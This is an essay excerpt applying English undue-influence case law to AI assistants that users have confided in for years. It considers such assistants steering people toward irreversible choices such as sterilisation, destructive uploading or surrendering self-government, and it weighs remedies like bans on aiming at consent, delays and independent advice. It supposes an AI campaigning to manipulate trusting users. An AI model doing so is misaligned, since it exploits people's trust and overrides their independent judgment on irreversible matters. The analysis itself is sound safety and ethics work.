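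In the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), Lord Nicholls explained when the recipient has to justify a transaction. Normally two things must be true:

1. One person placed trust in the other, or the other had gained some ascendancy over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives don't readily account for it.

The worse a transaction is for the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation it needs, so a birthday present to a parent needs none but a gift of nearly everything does. Courts presume that doctors and solicitors have influence, so a patient or client doesn't have to prove that she trusted them.

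Consent can be defective even when the person who benefits from it has behaved well. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal set aside a gift of £297,005 from a retired teacher, Dennis Pritler, to a neighbour who looked after him. The gift was about 92 per cent of his liquid assets. He had suggested it himself and returned to the idea over nearly a year, and the trial judge found that the neighbour hadn't pressed him. But nobody had told him how large the gift was, or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000. Lord Justice Ward added, quoting a textbook, that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence".

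An AI that someone has confided in for ten years easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what that person agrees to. Many couples decide against having children for ordinary reasons. But if a healthy 25-year-old woman asks for sterilisation or destructive uploading soon after her AI first raises it, her decision needs explaining, and so does a country's decision to give up self-government. The AI's developer would then have to show that people decided independently, and a transcript proving that everything the AI said was true wouldn't be enough to show that.

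Miss Skinner spent much of the money on the sisterhood's charitable work, not on her own comfort, and Lord Justice Bowen said that a person with dominant religious influence may not benefit "directly or indirectly". An AI's success at its task, or its developer's income, could reasonably count as a benefit too, even if the AI gains nothing for itself.

*Etridge* also bears on people who rely on consent that somebody else obtained. Banks had lent money to husbands or their companies against homes their wives partly owned. A bank that had reason to suspect undue influence could lose its security unless it took reasonable steps to make sure the wife understood what she was signing. A clinic is in a similar position if another company's AI has persuaded a woman to be sterilised. The clinic should check how she reached her decision before operating, even though it hasn't misled her itself.

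Judges explain the rule in two ways. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls treated it as a way to infer from the evidence that someone had abused his influence. In *Hammond*, the judges stressed public policy, which applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The second explanation suits AI better. Lindley thought courts had to protect people from influence that was impossible to prove, and nobody could reconstruct how ten years of private conversations had affected a woman's wish for children.

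The comparison fails when the result can't be reversed. A court can order someone to return money, but it can't undo uploading or sterilisation, so proof that the consent was independent has to come before the act, as with exploitative offers. After a permanent transfer of authority, there might be no independent court left to hear a complaint.

### Four remedies and what they cost

One response is to **discount consent that the AI caused**. In the valley, only people who would have agreed without the campaign could then waive their claims. The campaign would be worth 10 minus its cost, or 0, and the AI would do better to leave people alone. But this rule would harm people who wanted the change. Suppose that 30 women in 100 would have chosen sterilisation anyway, and 80 choose it after talking to the AI. Nobody can tell which 30 they are. If clinics refused all 80, they would override those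 30 and any others who had learned something true and important. It would be better to let the women have the operation but give the AI no reward in training for their consent. Each woman should make her decision with a doctor who has no interest in the outcome.

One safeguard would be to require approval from people the AI hasn't influenced. They couldn't consent for anyone else, but they could have a veto. Their answers would also provide a comparison. If 70 per cent of the AI's users favoured uploading and only 5 per cent of other people did, somebody would need to explain the gap. Such people would be hard to find once everyone used the same system. A country could ask volunteers to live without it for ten years, but they might lose good medical advice, and they would still hear its arguments from their friends. They might also reject uploading only because they knew less about it.

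**Forbidding the AI to aim at such consent** would deal with the incentive directly. The ban would have to be narrow, because an AI that helps surgeons needs to ask patients for permission. It might cover only irreversible steps towards ending humanity or human self-government. It would also have to bind the companies that operate the system, because they could otherwise supply the aim themselves. The main difficulty is checking compliance, because training can produce something that works like an aim even if no engineer intended one. Engineers could train two copies, reward only one when people agree, and see whether their conversations differ. The drawback of the ban is that an AI with excellent grounds for thinking that uploading would save dying people could not campaign for it.

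**Safeguards should include a delay, independent advice and, where possible, reversibility.** The AI should not raise the subject during the delay, which does little good if it keeps repeating its case. A woman with six months to live should have a shorter wait, since a year's delay would amount to a refusal. Advice can also fail, because someone may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence, as Lord Nicholls warned. An adviser who consults the same AI isn't independent of it. Reversibility is the best protection where it is possible, as with contraception or a ten-year mandate that voters can recall, but destructive uploading can't be reversed.

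Forbidding an AI to make people's consent its goal protects them most, because it removes the AI's reason to keep pressing them. But nobody can be sure that the ban has worked, so people still need time and independent advice before they decide, and they need the most of both when the choice is irreversible.

### Would silence be any better?

A critic could object that this argument treats an AI's silence as harmless, even though silence also influences people. Kanwal and Tran argue that a system that structures how people interact is never neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Suppose a woman asks her assistant whether she should have children, and it changes the subject. She may conclude that the question is shameful, or that there are no good reasons against having them. The assistant may then have blocked the kind of legitimate change that *The Value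 Change Problem* seeks to protect.

The objection defeats a total ban. The woman may carry a gene for a fatal disease, and the AI may know this from her records. If she asks about pregnancy and the AI keeps quiet about the gene, it wrongs her, because she has a claim to relevant information whichever choice it favours. This is true even if the information will probably persuade her not to have a child.

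Using inaction as the baseline also has a weakness. Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be hard to say what inaction would be in practice. If a woman has never used an assistant, inaction means leaving her alone, but if she consults it every day, refusing to answer her is itself an action. They think designers should be even more cautious about influence when the baseline is unclear.

But an AI can answer questions without campaigning. It can give the woman the strongest reasons on both sides, say which facts are uncertain and refer her to people who disagree with one another. It needn't bring the subject up again, or note which reason moved her most and use it to persuade her. One way to test an AI's answers is to ask whether it would have volunteered an equally relevant fact that pointed the other way.

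Knutsson's demand for equal treatment applies here too. If an AI may not campaign for childlessness, it shouldn't campaign for large families either, since governments worried about falling birth rates could misuse the AI just as easily. Rules could reasonably be stricter about extinction, because a society that has had too many children can have fewer later, but it can't recover from having had none. That would justify longer delays and more independent advice, but not hiding the arguments.

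Forbidding AIs to campaign for ending humanity would not stop people from learning the arguments for it. Libraries would still have Benatar's books, and people who agreed with him could still write, lecture and stand for office. An AI could summarise his arguments and the best replies to them for anyone who asked. The case would reach people more slowly than if an AI pressed it on them, and they would hear it from human advocates they could question and outvote.
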